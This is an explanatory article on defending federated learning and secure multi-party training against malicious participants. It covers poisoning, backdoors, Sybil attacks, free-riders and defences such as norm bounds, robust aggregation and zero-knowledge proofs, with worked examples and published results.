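# Defending Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning Against Malicious Participants

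## How collaborative training hides data, and why that hides cheating

Privacy-preserving collaborative learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together without showing one another their data. Hospitals that may not pool patient records can use it, as can a company that wants to improve a phone keyboard from what people type. Most systems follow one of two designs. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own machine and sends a central server only the changes it would make to the model. In the other design, participants split their data into random-looking pieces and send them to a few computers, which do all the training on those pieces. Both designs keep honest participants' data private, but they also hide a dishonest participant's contribution from anyone who might have objected to it.

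### One round of federated learning

A federated system trains in rounds. The server holds the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. As Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation*, describe a round, the server picks a group of devices, the clients, and each downloads the parameters. Each client then runs some steps of stochastic gradient descent on its own examples, a procedure that nudges the parameters so as to reduce the model's errors, and subtracts the old parameters from the new ones. The difference is the client's update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, give formulas that, with equal weights for all $m$ clients, come to

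$$\Delta w_i = w_i - w, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta w_i$$

where $w$ is the current model, $w_i$ is client $i$'s version after local training, and $\eta$ sets how far the server moves.

Collaborative training appeals to regulators because the raw data stay at their source, as the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) briefing *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) makes clear. But an update still carries traces of the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts the next word in a text message, where someone who inspects a user's latest update can sometimes learn individual words the user typed. The server doesn't need to inspect individual updates, since the formula above uses only their sum.

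### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' update vectors without learning any individual vector. In the 2017 design, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

In a simple example, three clients, A, B and C, have single-number updates of 4, 7 and 2. All arithmetic is modulo 1000, so a result outside 0 to 999 wraps around, as hours do on a clock. A and B agree on the mask 583, A and C on 312, and B and C on 907.

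| Client | Own number | Masks | Sends to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 583 + 312 | 899 |
| B | 7 | − 583 + 907 | 331 |
| C | 2 | − 312 − 907 | 783 |

The server adds 899, 331 and 783 and gets 2013, which is 13 modulo 1000, the correct sum. It learns nothing else, because any three numbers that add up to 13 could have produced the same messages with different masks.

If C enters 900 instead of 2 but follows every other step faithfully, C sends 681, the server's total becomes 911, and the average rises from a little over 4 to about 304. If everyone knows that honest numbers lie between 0 and 9, the server can tell that something went wrong, since three such numbers cannot add up to more than 27. But it cannot tell who cheated, because 681 looks no more suspicious than C's earlier 783 or A's 899. C could also cheat undetected by entering 998, which acts as −2 modulo 1000. The total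 would then be 9, which is plausible even though A and B alone contributed 11.

Bonawitz and colleagues, who designed the 2017 protocol, expected the server to notice obviously malformed sums and rerun the round with other clients, but conceded that a client that, for instance, doubled its real values would be hard to detect. Because the masks cancel in the sum, they do not weaken a harmful update. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), a scheme for forecasting the charging demand of electric vehicles, they cancel so exactly that training proceeds bit for bit as it would without them. Lycklama and colleagues stress that a single client's update can shift a plain average arbitrarily far. Some defences compare updates and discard the odd ones, but they require somebody to see the updates. Running these defences on hidden updates would take general-purpose secure computation among the clients, which Lycklama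 and colleagues consider too demanding to be practical.

A working protocol also has to survive phones that lose their connection. If C vanishes after agreeing on masks, 312 and 907 stay in the total and ruin it. The remedy is secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces that reveal it only when enough of them come together. To share the secret 5 among three people so that any two can recover it, draw the line $y = 5 + 3x$ and hand out its heights at $x = 1, 2, 3$, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two heights fix the line and hence its starting point, 5. One height fits a line from every possible starting point. (Real schemes do this modulo a large prime.)

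In the 2017 protocol, clients share the keys to their masks in this way, so that the survivors can help the server remove a missing client's masks. But if C was only slow, its message may arrive after the server has reconstructed C's masks, and the server can then read C's update. To prevent this, each client adds a second, personal mask. If a client dropped out, the survivors reveal the shares for its pairwise masks. Otherwise, they reveal the shares for its personal mask. They never reveal both for the same client. A later variant, SecAgg+, pairs each client with only some of the others. According to *DisAgg* (2026), this cuts the server's communication from the order of $N^2$ to $N \log N$ for $N$ clients.

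### Whole numbers that wrap around

Model parameters are real numbers such as 0.37, but the masks above are integers modulo 1000, and their hiding depends on the wrap-around. Adding a mask drawn uniformly from 0 to 999 to any input, modulo 1000, gives a result that is also uniformly distributed over that range. There is no uniform distribution over all real numbers, so a masked real number would always reveal something about the original number's size. Rounding errors would also keep real-valued masks from cancelling exactly.

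Clients therefore encode their parameters first. In the usual method, described by Bonawitz and colleagues in 2019, each client clips every entry to a fixed range from $-t$ to $t$ and rounds it to one of $\kappa$ evenly spaced levels, numbered from 0 to $\kappa - 1$. With $t = 1$ and 201 levels, −1 becomes 0, zero becomes 100 and 0.37 becomes 137. Three clients with 0.37, −0.12 and 0.05 enter 137, 88 and 105. The server gets the sum, 330, subtracts an offset of 100 for each client, and converts the remaining 30 back to 0.30. The modulus has to be large enough that an honest sum never wraps around. For $n$ clients, $n\kappa$ is enough, which is 603 here. Other systems use a convenient power of two; *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) works modulo $2^{32}$.

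The extra range that prevents overflow also lets a malicious client enter oversized values, because clipping happens on the client's own device and the client can skip it. In the example, the largest honest entry is 200, which decodes to 1.00, but a malicious client could enter 600, which decodes to 5.00. With 1,024 clients and 16-bit entries, the modulus needs 26 bits, so one client can enter a number about a thousand times the largest honest one. The 2017 paper acknowledges in a footnote that an out-of-range entry gives its sender a disproportionate influence on the result.

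### Training wholly on hidden data

The second design, multi-party computation (MPC), can do more than add up updates. It lets several parties compute any agreed function of their private inputs, including an entire training run, so that each learns only the output. Because traffic grows with the square of the number of computing parties, thousands of data owners cannot all take part directly. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Damie, Peter and colleagues, 2025) describes the common solution, outsourced training, in which the owners secret-share their data among a small group of servers and then disconnect.

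Magara, Havemann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, built such a system for hospitals. Each hospital splits every measurement into two random shares that add up to it modulo $2^{64}$ and sends one to each of two servers. In small numbers, modulo 1000, the value 7 might become 640 and 367. To add two hidden values, each server adds the shares it holds, with no communication. Multiplication takes more work. A third server, the helper, deals out shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c = ab$. To multiply hidden $x$ and $y$, the two main servers jointly reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are, and then compute shares of

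$$xy = c + d\,b + e\,a + d\,e.$$

With $x = 7$, $y = 4$, $a = 5$ and $b = 9$, this gives $45 + 18 - 25 - 10 = 28$. A neural network is mostly additions and multiplications, so the servers can train one this way, with special routines for steps such as comparisons. Magara and colleagues trained one in about 20 minutes over a fast local network. On one benchmark, its accuracy was 0.727, compared with 0.721 for ordinary training on visible data. This difference is far smaller than the variation between test splits.

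Hiding the data also hides two kinds of cheating. A hospital can split invented measurements into shares that look as random as shares of real ones. A server can add 100 to its share of a product, which shifts the hidden product by 100.

Homomorphic encryption is a third way to hide the data. *How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes it as letting a server compute directly on encrypted data and return an encrypted result, with substantial though falling overhead. PriCell, an earlier system for the same medical task, trains under this kind of encryption. Its designers dropped some parts of the network to keep the computation feasible, and it scored 0.633, compared with 0.727 for the MPC version. Its reported training time was about 1,550 seconds with ten parties on a one-gigabit network, while the MPC version needed about 2,700 seconds at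 that network speed. As with the earlier methods, a defender can't spot an absurd value by inspecting it, because once encrypted it looks like any other ciphertext.

### Sealed values and proofs about them

Two further tools make it possible to check something without seeing it. One is a commitment, a sealed value that its author can no longer change and others cannot read. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) uses the Pedersen commitment, which combines a message $m$ and a random number $o$ with two public constants $G$ and $H$ as $m \cdot G + o \cdot H$. A toy version in ordinary arithmetic multiplies where this formula adds, so the commitment is $2^m \times 3^o$ modulo 23. A client that seals 4 with $o = 7$ publishes 9. Nobody can read the 4 from it, because $2^5 \times 3^0$ is also 9, and every other message from 0 to 10 has some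 $o$ that gives 9 too. To swap the 4 for a 5 later, the client would have to find the $o$ that gives 9 with a message of 5. This is easy modulo 23 and is meant to be infeasible in the enormous groups that real systems use.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about a hidden value is true and reveals nothing else about the value. Suppose the client has also published 6, which is $2^4 \times 3^2$ modulo 23, and wants to show that both commitments contain the same number. Dividing 9 by 6 modulo 23 gives 13. If the contents match, the powers of 2 cancel and the client knows an exponent that turns 3 into 13, here 5. It proves this knowledge in three moves:

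1. The client picks a random number, say 6, and sends $3^6$, which is 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The client answers $6 + 3 \times 5 = 21$, which counts as 10 because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.

The verifier checks that $3^{10}$ equals $16 \times 13^3$, and both are 8. The random 6 hides the 5 in the answer. A client whose two numbers differ would not know a suitable exponent and could prepare for only one challenge in 11. In a real group, the chance of cheating successfully is negligible. The client usually derives the challenge from a hash function, which makes the proof a single message.

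A defender wants a proof that, for example, the number hidden by these masks lies between 0 and 9. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this in 2017 but left it for later, because with the techniques they knew, even one such proof would have taken more resources than the whole protocol.

### Three questions about one sum

Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn others' data from the messages they see, from malicious parties, which may deviate in any way. The hospital system of Magara and colleagues is secure only if all three servers are at worst semi-honest and do not collude, so it would not detect the server that adds 100. Protocols against malicious servers add information for checking the shares. In *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026), for example, each server also holds a share of an authentication code for every hidden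 value.

"Secure against malicious parties" means less than "safe from malicious participants", as the three clients show. If C enters 900 and masks it correctly, the input is wrong. If C enters its true 2 but subtracts 212 instead of 312, the computation is wrong and the total comes out as 113. If all three clients behave but the server announces 500, the combined result is wrong. A defender therefore has to check whether the input is acceptable, whether each party computed what the protocol prescribes, and whether the published result is correct. These checks partly overlap (a server that announces 500 has also broken the protocol), but they require different evidence. Checking inputs also requires someone to decide what counts as acceptable, which cryptography cannot do.

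The standard definition of malicious security covers whether the parties computed as prescribed. It compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted person who collects everyone's inputs, computes the function and returns the output. A protocol is secure if cheaters can do no more harm than they could in that imaginary setting. C can submit 900 in that setting too, so the definition does not count doing so as cheating.

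Papers in the field often acknowledge this in their statements of scope. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) notes that maliciously secure MPC stops clients from deviating from the protocol but leaves the model open to poisoning, which is corruption through bad data or crafted updates. Damie and colleagues exclude forged inputs from their threat model, "in line with related works", and *FedPoP* (2025) puts client-side attacks out of scope in a footnote. Lesaignoux and colleagues instead filter out suspicious updates and prove to outsiders that the server applied the filter and summed correctly, but their server sees every update in the clear. They leave out privacy from the server because handling all three threats at once was too much for one article.

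Protocols also differ in what happens when someone cheats. Under security with abort, the honest parties detect the cheating but may have to stop without a result. Under robustness, they still get a correct result. Robustness is possible for every function when malicious parties are a minority and everyone can broadcast reliably. When half or more of the parties may be malicious, security with abort is in general the strongest guarantee possible. The 2017 aggregation protocol guarantees less than either. It tolerates clients that stop responding, up to a third of them in one setting, and keeps honest updates private even when clients and server actively cheat. It does not guarantee a correct sum, or any sum at all, because a client that sends malformed messages can make enough others quit to end the round. Even a fully robust protocol would include C's 900 in the sum, and everyone would receive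 911.

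## Listing what a malicious participant can do

Entering a false value, as C did with 900 in the three-client example, is about the crudest thing a dishonest participant can do. Subtler faults leave different traces, and a check that stops one may miss another, so a defender starts by listing the possible faults. A participant can give the protocol a bad input or carry out its steps incorrectly. Both are worse when one attacker controls many participants.

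### Bad data and crafted updates

An attacker can corrupt the shared model by corrupting its own training data and then training on it exactly as the protocol prescribes, which is called data poisoning. A client might relabel every handwritten 7 as a 1, or add invented records. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), wrong labels are generally easier to detect than poisoned examples with correct labels, because a wrong label doesn't match its example. But only someone who can see the data can notice the mismatch. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, consider water plants that jointly train an intrusion detector. A corrupt plant can include sensor readings from an attack and mark them as normal operation, which teaches the shared detector to ignore that attack. The plant does every calculation correctly, so its update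 looks like one from an honest plant.

In model poisoning, the client writes the update itself, so it can send updates that no dataset could produce. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to x is always 0 or 1. No data can turn that slope into 50, but a client that writes its own update can enter 50. In the paper's simulations of plain averaging on a handwriting task, bad data at 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while crafted updates from only 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%. However, model poisoning requires the attacker to take over the training software on each device, while data poisoning requires control of the data alone.

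*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) divides attacks that use crafted updates into blind attacks, in which a client alters only its own update, and informed ones, which use knowledge of other clients' updates to stay within the range a defence accepts. A single test can miss even blind attacks. For example, a test of an update's length can detect added random noise, which makes the update longer, but not a reversal of every entry's sign, which leaves the length unchanged.

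### How far one update can move the average

If a client adds an extra vector $e$ to its honest update, the average over $m$ equally weighted clients moves by $e/m$. To shift the average by $d$, the client must add $m \times d$. C entered 898 more than its true 2, so the average of three moved by 898/3, or about 299. In one experiment by Lycklama and colleagues, a single client among 40 multiplied its update by 100 and in one round planted a backdoor, which is a wrong behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chose.

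A norm bound is a rule that rejects any update longer than some limit $B$. Under such a rule,

$$\|\Delta w_i\| \le B \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \left\|\frac{1}{m}\,\Delta w_i\right\| \le \frac{B}{m}.$$

With $B = 5$ and $m = 40$, one client can move the average by at most 0.125 compared with sending zeros. Four colluding clients can move it by up to 0.5, and they can push in the same direction again in the next round. A single client has more influence in a smaller federation. With five hospitals and the same bound, one hospital can move the average by up to 1.

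The formula assumes equal weights, but many systems weight each client by the number of training examples it reports. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) points out that a client can dominate the average by reporting a large number. If 39 clients hold 1,000 records each and a fortieth claims 39,000, the fortieth receives half the total weight, and its limit rises from 0.125 to 2.5.

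A client can also send an oversized update by entering a value outside the agreed encoding, such as the 600 entered where honest entries stop at 200. This needs a separate check because encoded values wrap around, so a limit on an update's length means little until everyone agrees which real number each code stands for. The same problem arises when training runs entirely on hidden data, since a hospital can secret-share an age of 4,000 or a diagnosis that is neither yes nor no.

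### Damage that shows in the accuracy, and damage that doesn't

Some attackers only want the model to work badly. Lycklama and colleagues expect the server to notice this eventually, because accuracy stops improving. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less confident. A collapse in accuracy is obvious, but an operator with no benchmark for the task may not recognize a small loss. If a model could reach 85% and an attack holds it at 78% to 82%, the operator may conclude that the model can't do better.

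Backdoors are harder to see. One backdoor studied by Lycklama and colleagues makes an image classifier label green cars as birds. If green cars make up one in a thousand test images, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) notes that the attacker also has a reason to protect the model's ordinary performance, since nobody deploys a visibly damaged model. Attackers don't always succeed. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that one backdoor attack on a dataset of purchases worked well only at a setting where ordinary accuracy collapsed. Monitoring accuracy therefore detects only the backdoors that noticeably reduce it.

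### Skipped work and wrong messages

Some participants cheat to save effort. These free-riders want the finished model without contributing data or computation. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists the usual ways to fake a contribution: returning the received model unchanged, adding a little noise to it, or submitting the difference between the last two shared models. Returning the model unchanged amounts to an update of zero, so if one of five equally weighted hospitals does this, the average update is four fifths of what the other four would produce alone. Training usually still converges, but the model is worse. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) reasonably assumes that free-riders are a minority, since there would be no good model to take if most participants did nothing.

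A server that sees every update can sometimes spot free-riders, for instance when two of them submit identical vectors, but masks hide such matches. The direct remedy is a proof of training, a zero-knowledge proof that an update results from running the agreed procedure on data the client has committed to. However, *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which verifies local training by a different method, explicitly distinguishes faithful execution from good data. In *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), one of five simulated clients copied a very small dataset until it matched the others in size. The client trained genuinely and its record count looked normal, yet it contributed almost nothing.

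A malicious client can also attack the protocol itself. C threw the total off by 100 with one wrong mask. In a real system, a client can do this to every entry of the update and turn the sum into noise. *Flamingo* (2023) describes an extension of secure aggregation that lets an honest server always detect when malicious clients have spoiled the sum, but detection alone does not identify those clients. According to *Armadillo* (2025), some earlier protocols can only abort at that point, so one client can stop every round it joins.

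In MPC, the corresponding fault is a wrong message, like the one from the server that added 100 to its share of a product. Assigning blame is difficult here too. In the two-server setting of *TAPAS* (2026), a server that receives inconsistent values cannot tell whether the client or the other server caused them. Where participants vote on one another's updates, as in the decentralised systems that Abed and colleagues study, a dishonest voter can reject a valid update to damage a rival.

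### One participant posing as many

Every per-client limit assumes that each client is a separate participant. In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many false identities. If ten false hospitals join ten real ones under a norm bound of $B$, the attacker can move the average by $B/2$.

To measure the effect, Tertulino and colleagues divided real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Each false hospital trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. The researchers scored the model by its AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model scored about 0.87 without an attack.

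| False hospitals joining ten real ones | Plain average | Median of each parameter | Admission by credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.741 | 0.883 | 0.872 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.186 | 0.873 |

Taking the median of each parameter instead of the average worked while the attackers were a minority and failed once they made up half. Admitting only hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority kept out all the fake ones but did not stop real hospitals from attacking. When the two largest of the ten hospitals reversed their own labels, three runs ended with scores of 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Combining credentials with the median kept the score at 0.893, though a median takes a lot of computation on hidden updates.

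False identities are also cheap. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) assumes that control of a hijacked device costs $1 and that one device in 100 runs the application under attack. An attacker who needs 100 genuine clients must then buy control of 10,000 devices for $10,000. The same number of fake clients costs $100, so blocking fake clients is the first priority.

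### Millions of phones, or five hospitals

Earlier papers commonly assume that an attacker controls 25% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that for Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations, this would mean controlling 250 million phones. They estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. At their figure of roughly $25 per phone, buying 0.01% of a billion phones, or 100,000 devices, would cost $2.5 million, not including pay for engineers to keep the malicious software working.

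Few of those phones take part in any one round. If a fraction $\rho$ of all clients is corrupt and the server picks $C$ at random, the number of corrupt clients in the round follows a binomial distribution, the model that *DROP* (2025) uses. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - \rho)^C.$$

With $\rho = 0.0001$ and $C = 1{,}000$, this is 9.5%. About nine rounds out of ten have no attacker, and in the rest a norm bound limits a lone attacker to a thousandth of $B$. A low-overhead limit on every client, together with protection against fake accounts, therefore prevents much of the harm. These measures don't help against masks that fail to cancel, because a single client can ruin the whole sum however many others take part.

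With five hospitals, one corrupt member is 20% of the federation and joins every round. Two make 40%, and three are a majority, which defeats any defence that relies on comparing members with one another. Such comparisons are also weak because hospitals treat different patients, so an honest but unusual hospital can look like an attacker. But the members know one another by name, have signed contracts and own enough hardware for computationally demanding proofs. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is unlikely to be a major risk among such organisations. Contracts do not bind outsiders who break into a member's network, however. Nijsse and colleagues, who assume two corrupt plants out of five or three out of ten, cite a count of 119 ransomware groups active against industrial organisations in 2025, with intruders staying inside the networks for 42 days on average. This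 is evidence that outsiders get into such organisations, but not that they poison models there.

Other recent papers differ widely in the share of clients they assume to be corrupt. *DP2Guard* (2025), a scheme for industrial devices, allows up to half, as do Lesaignoux and colleagues for federations of organisations. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) tests shares from 8% to 44%. Chen and colleagues argue for 1% to 10%, with clients chosen at random. These figures are based on convention or on arguments about cost, and the experiments measure only how much harm a given share does.

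Chen and colleagues support their lower range with a calculation. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four picked in 99% of rounds. Chen and colleagues also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 1 in 100,000, but this is the chance for one particular client. An attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients has at least one picked in 67% of rounds, and has a 13% chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds.

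Their simulations suggest that backdoors become weaker and less stable under realistic conditions, but several attacks on image and text models remained highly effective. They leave oversized updates off their list, partly because more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed do not use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates. A defender whose system hides updates has to add oversized updates back to the list. Of the 14 platforms in their survey, 11 offer no defence against poisoning.

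### The faults side by side

| Fault | Visible sign when contributions are hidden | Kind of check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled or planted data | Lower accuracy if the damage is broad, none for a good backdoor | Tests on the hidden data, or comparison of updates |
| Crafted update of normal size | The same | Comparison of updates, or a proof of training |
| Oversized update | A jump in the total, with no culprit | Norm bound on each hidden update |
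| Value outside the encoding | An impossible total in extreme cases | Range check on every entry |
| Exaggerated record count | Usually none | Cap on weights, or a count tied to committed data |
| Skipped or reused training | Slower learning, often too slight to notice | Proof of training, or repeating a sample of the work |
| Masks that do not cancel | A meaningless sum, with no culprit | Proof that each client used the agreed masks |
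| Wrong message inside MPC | None, or a failed run | Authentication codes on the shares |
| Many false identities | Sometimes a surge of new accounts | Credentials or device checks at admission |

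## Choosing the validity rule: what a limit on updates stops and what it misses

A validity rule is the condition a contribution must meet before the server accepts it. Rules that test more properties of an update can stop more attacks, but they take more work to check when the update is hidden, and some of them reject honest clients whose data are unusual. The right choice also depends on how many clients an attacker is likely to control.

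### Limits on a single update

The simplest rule gives every entry of an update the same range, from $-B$ to $B$. This limits the update's L-infinity norm, which is the size of its largest entry. An L2 bound limits the vector's ordinary length instead. For an update $u$ with $\ell$ entries,

$$\|u\|_\infty = \max_j |u_j|, \qquad \|u\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j} u_j^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\ell}\;\|u\|_\infty.$$

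Both rules assume only that honest updates are small. An L2 bound gives honest clients more freedom to change a few parameters a lot and the rest very little. An L-infinity bound allows a larger total change. Lycklama and colleagues tested an image classifier with about 273,000 parameters. With an L-infinity bound of 0.05 per entry, an update that reaches the limit everywhere has an L2 norm of about 26, while the L2 bound they used for the same classifier was 5. Either bound stopped the backdoor they tried on common images, with little or no loss of accuracy.

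Limits on individual entries are easier to check on hidden data than an L2 bound. A client can prove separately that each entry is within the limit, and the server can demand proofs for only a random sample, because an attack that depends on size has to enlarge many entries. In one oversized update that Lycklama and colleagues examined, 81.8% of the entries broke the limit, compared with 0.87% in an honest update before clipping. For an L2 bound, the client must also prove facts about the squares and their sum, and sampling is unsafe because squares can wrap around in modular arithmetic. Modulo 1000, for example, an entry of 500 has the square 250,000, which counts as 0. The sum of squares would then look small, so the client must also prove that every entry is in range.

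Some systems add up yes-or-no answers instead of model updates, for example which of 1,000 symptoms a clinic has seen this week. The natural rule is that every entry is 0 or 1 and at most $k$ entries are 1. Checking this takes little computation, since (with a prime modulus) an entry $x$ is 0 or 1 exactly when $x(x-1) = 0$, and the number of ones is the sum of the entries. The rule assumes that an honest client never has more than $k$ positive answers. Each client can add at most 1 to any symptom's count and at most $k$ across all the counts, but it can still give false answers within those limits.

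### Similarity to a reference update

A limit on length takes no account of direction. The update (3, 4) has length 5, and so does its exact opposite, (−3, −4). Cosine similarity measures direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. It ignores length, so (300, 400) and (3, 4) have a similarity of 1, and a defender who uses it also needs a norm bound.

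The rule also needs something to compare updates with. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small trusted dataset to get a reference update, then weights each client by its update's similarity to that reference, counting negative values as zero. *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a client can compute its own weight and prove in zero knowledge that the weight is correct, because the only secret is its own update. A related rule, the norm ball, accepts any update within a fixed distance of the reference.

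Both rules assume that the trusted data resemble the clients' data. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *SecureAFL* that this assumption is often unrealistic. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoid the need for trusted data by comparing each update with the sum of all updates, but attackers contribute to that sum. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker can also evade a rule that rewards updates whose direction agrees with the current model, by crafting updates that agree with it.

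### Why medians and outlier filters cost so much

Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far. For example, five clients might send the numbers 2, 5, 6, 8 and 100, where the client that sends 100 is malicious.

- The plain average is 24.2, while the four honest numbers average 5.25.
- The median is 6.
- The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 6.33.
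- Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. With one suspected attacker among five clients, it adds up each client's squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The client that sent 6 has the lowest total, $1 + 4 = 5$, so the result is 6.
- A limit of 9 would leave the attacker free to send 9, and the average would be 6.

All of this is easy on visible numbers, but on hidden numbers even a multiplication needs communication, and a comparison takes more work still. As Lesaignoux and colleagues explain, the computation must always run as long as the worst case, because stopping early would reveal something about the values. Sorting takes many comparisons, and the median and trimmed mean need a separate sort for every parameter of the model. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates. With 40 clients and 273,000 parameters, this takes about 213 million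 multiplications, compared with 11 million to compute the lengths of all the updates. With 5,000 clients in a round, a size that Shejwalkar and colleagues mention for production systems, there are about 12.5 million pairs.

Encryption that supports only addition cannot compute these rules. Fully homomorphic encryption can, but Fan and colleagues report that it is often 85 or more times slower. Clients can't take over the work with zero-knowledge proofs either, because a client can prove that its own update is short but not that it lies close to updates it has never seen.

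These rules can also lower accuracy when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients holding different mixes of images. The plain average, the norm bound and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached 46.9% because it keeps one client's update and discards the rest. A variant that averages several selected updates reached 86.2%.

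### One malicious round, or hundreds

The most detailed tests of norm bounds against backdoors come from Lycklama and colleagues, who used two tasks. In the first, 3,383 simulated clients, each with one person's handwriting, trained a model to read digits, and the server picked 30 of them per round. In the second, 100 clients trained a model on CIFAR-10, and the server picked 40 per round. One of the picked clients was malicious and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s in the first task, or label green cars as birds in the second.

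Without a bound, the attacker could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 on digits and by 100 on CIFAR-10. This failed under an L2 bound of 4 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10, even when the attacker knew the bound and used any of three methods designed to work within it. A malicious client that took part in every round without a bound kept its backdoor working on more than 95% of the targeted digits and more than 80% of the green cars. Bounds of 1 on digits and 5 on CIFAR-10 prevented this and barely affected ordinary accuracy.

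The bound was less effective against backdoors on rare inputs. The researchers repeated the attack with 7s written in the European style, with a bar through the middle, and with photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not occur in CIFAR-10. One bounded round was still not enough to plant the backdoor, but a malicious client present in every round got its chosen wrong answer on half of the targeted images after about 75 rounds on the digit task and 500 on CIFAR-10. Under the same bound, the success rate of backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10% throughout.

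Lycklama and colleagues attribute the difference to memorisation. Real datasets contain many rare kinds of example, and an accurate model has to learn each kind from very few instances. When an attacker trains the model to label green cars as birds, honest clients with pictures of cars undo almost all of the change within a few rounds. Hardly any honest client has a barred 7, so nobody undoes a change to how the model labels barred 7s, and small changes accumulate. With a bound of 5 and 40 equally weighted clients, one attacker can move the model by 1.25 over ten unopposed rounds.

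Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the model almost perfectly memorised the attacker's labels for images of random noise, which no honest client holds, in under 100 rounds. In the other, stamping a pixel pattern on ordinary images, which makes them rare, raised the attack's success by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on CIFAR-10. The attack also worked on rare inputs using only mislabelled data, so a proof that the client trained correctly would not stop it.

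The attacker does have to take part repeatedly. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that this would require controlling more than 1% of all clients, which in a large deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices. If 1% of the clients in their digit task were malicious, about 26% of rounds would include at least one. But when only five hospitals train a model together, a single malicious hospital takes part in every round.

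### Setting the bound

A bound that is too loose lets the attacker enlarge its update, as happened in Lycklama and colleagues' experiments with bounds of 10 on the digit task and 30 on CIFAR-10. A bound that is too tight, 0.1 and 1 respectively, slows learning because honest clients have to shrink their updates drastically. No fixed bound suits every system, because the length of an honest update depends on the model, the training settings and the data. Honest updates also get shorter as training converges, so a bound that fits the first rounds is too loose later.

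Their solution is to ask the clients in each round how long their updates are and to set

$$B = 1.5 \times \operatorname{median}\big(\|\Delta w_1\|_2, \ldots, \|\Delta w_m\|_2\big).$$

Using the median itself as the bound would exclude about half of the clients, so the bound is set at 1.5 times the median. If four honest clients report update lengths of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 3.1 and a malicious one reports 50, the median is 2.4 and the bound is 3.6. The average is 11.9, which would give a bound of nearly 18. Clients do not need to prove that their reports are true, because false reports from a minority cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest lengths. They only need to prove afterwards that their updates are within the bound.

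The formula produced bounds of 0.24 to 0.86 on the digit task and 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10. These bounds stopped backdoors on common inputs without slowing training. With the bound at 15 times the median, such backdoors often succeeded, but attacks on overall accuracy began to work only at about 30 times. A defender who loosens the bound until attacks reduce accuracy will therefore have let in backdoors well before that point.

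### When the attacker has more clients or more knowledge

Shejwalkar and colleagues make the strongest case that a norm bound is enough for large federations. They simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients under attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. At the attacker shares they consider realistic, a norm bound limited the accuracy loss to 1 percentage point or less, and robust rules that need more computation did no better. But in a 5,000-round run where 0.1% of clients sent crafted updates, ten times the share they consider realistic, accuracy fell by up to 5 points with the norm bound and not at all with the trimmed mean or the Krum variant. The experiments did not test backdoors.

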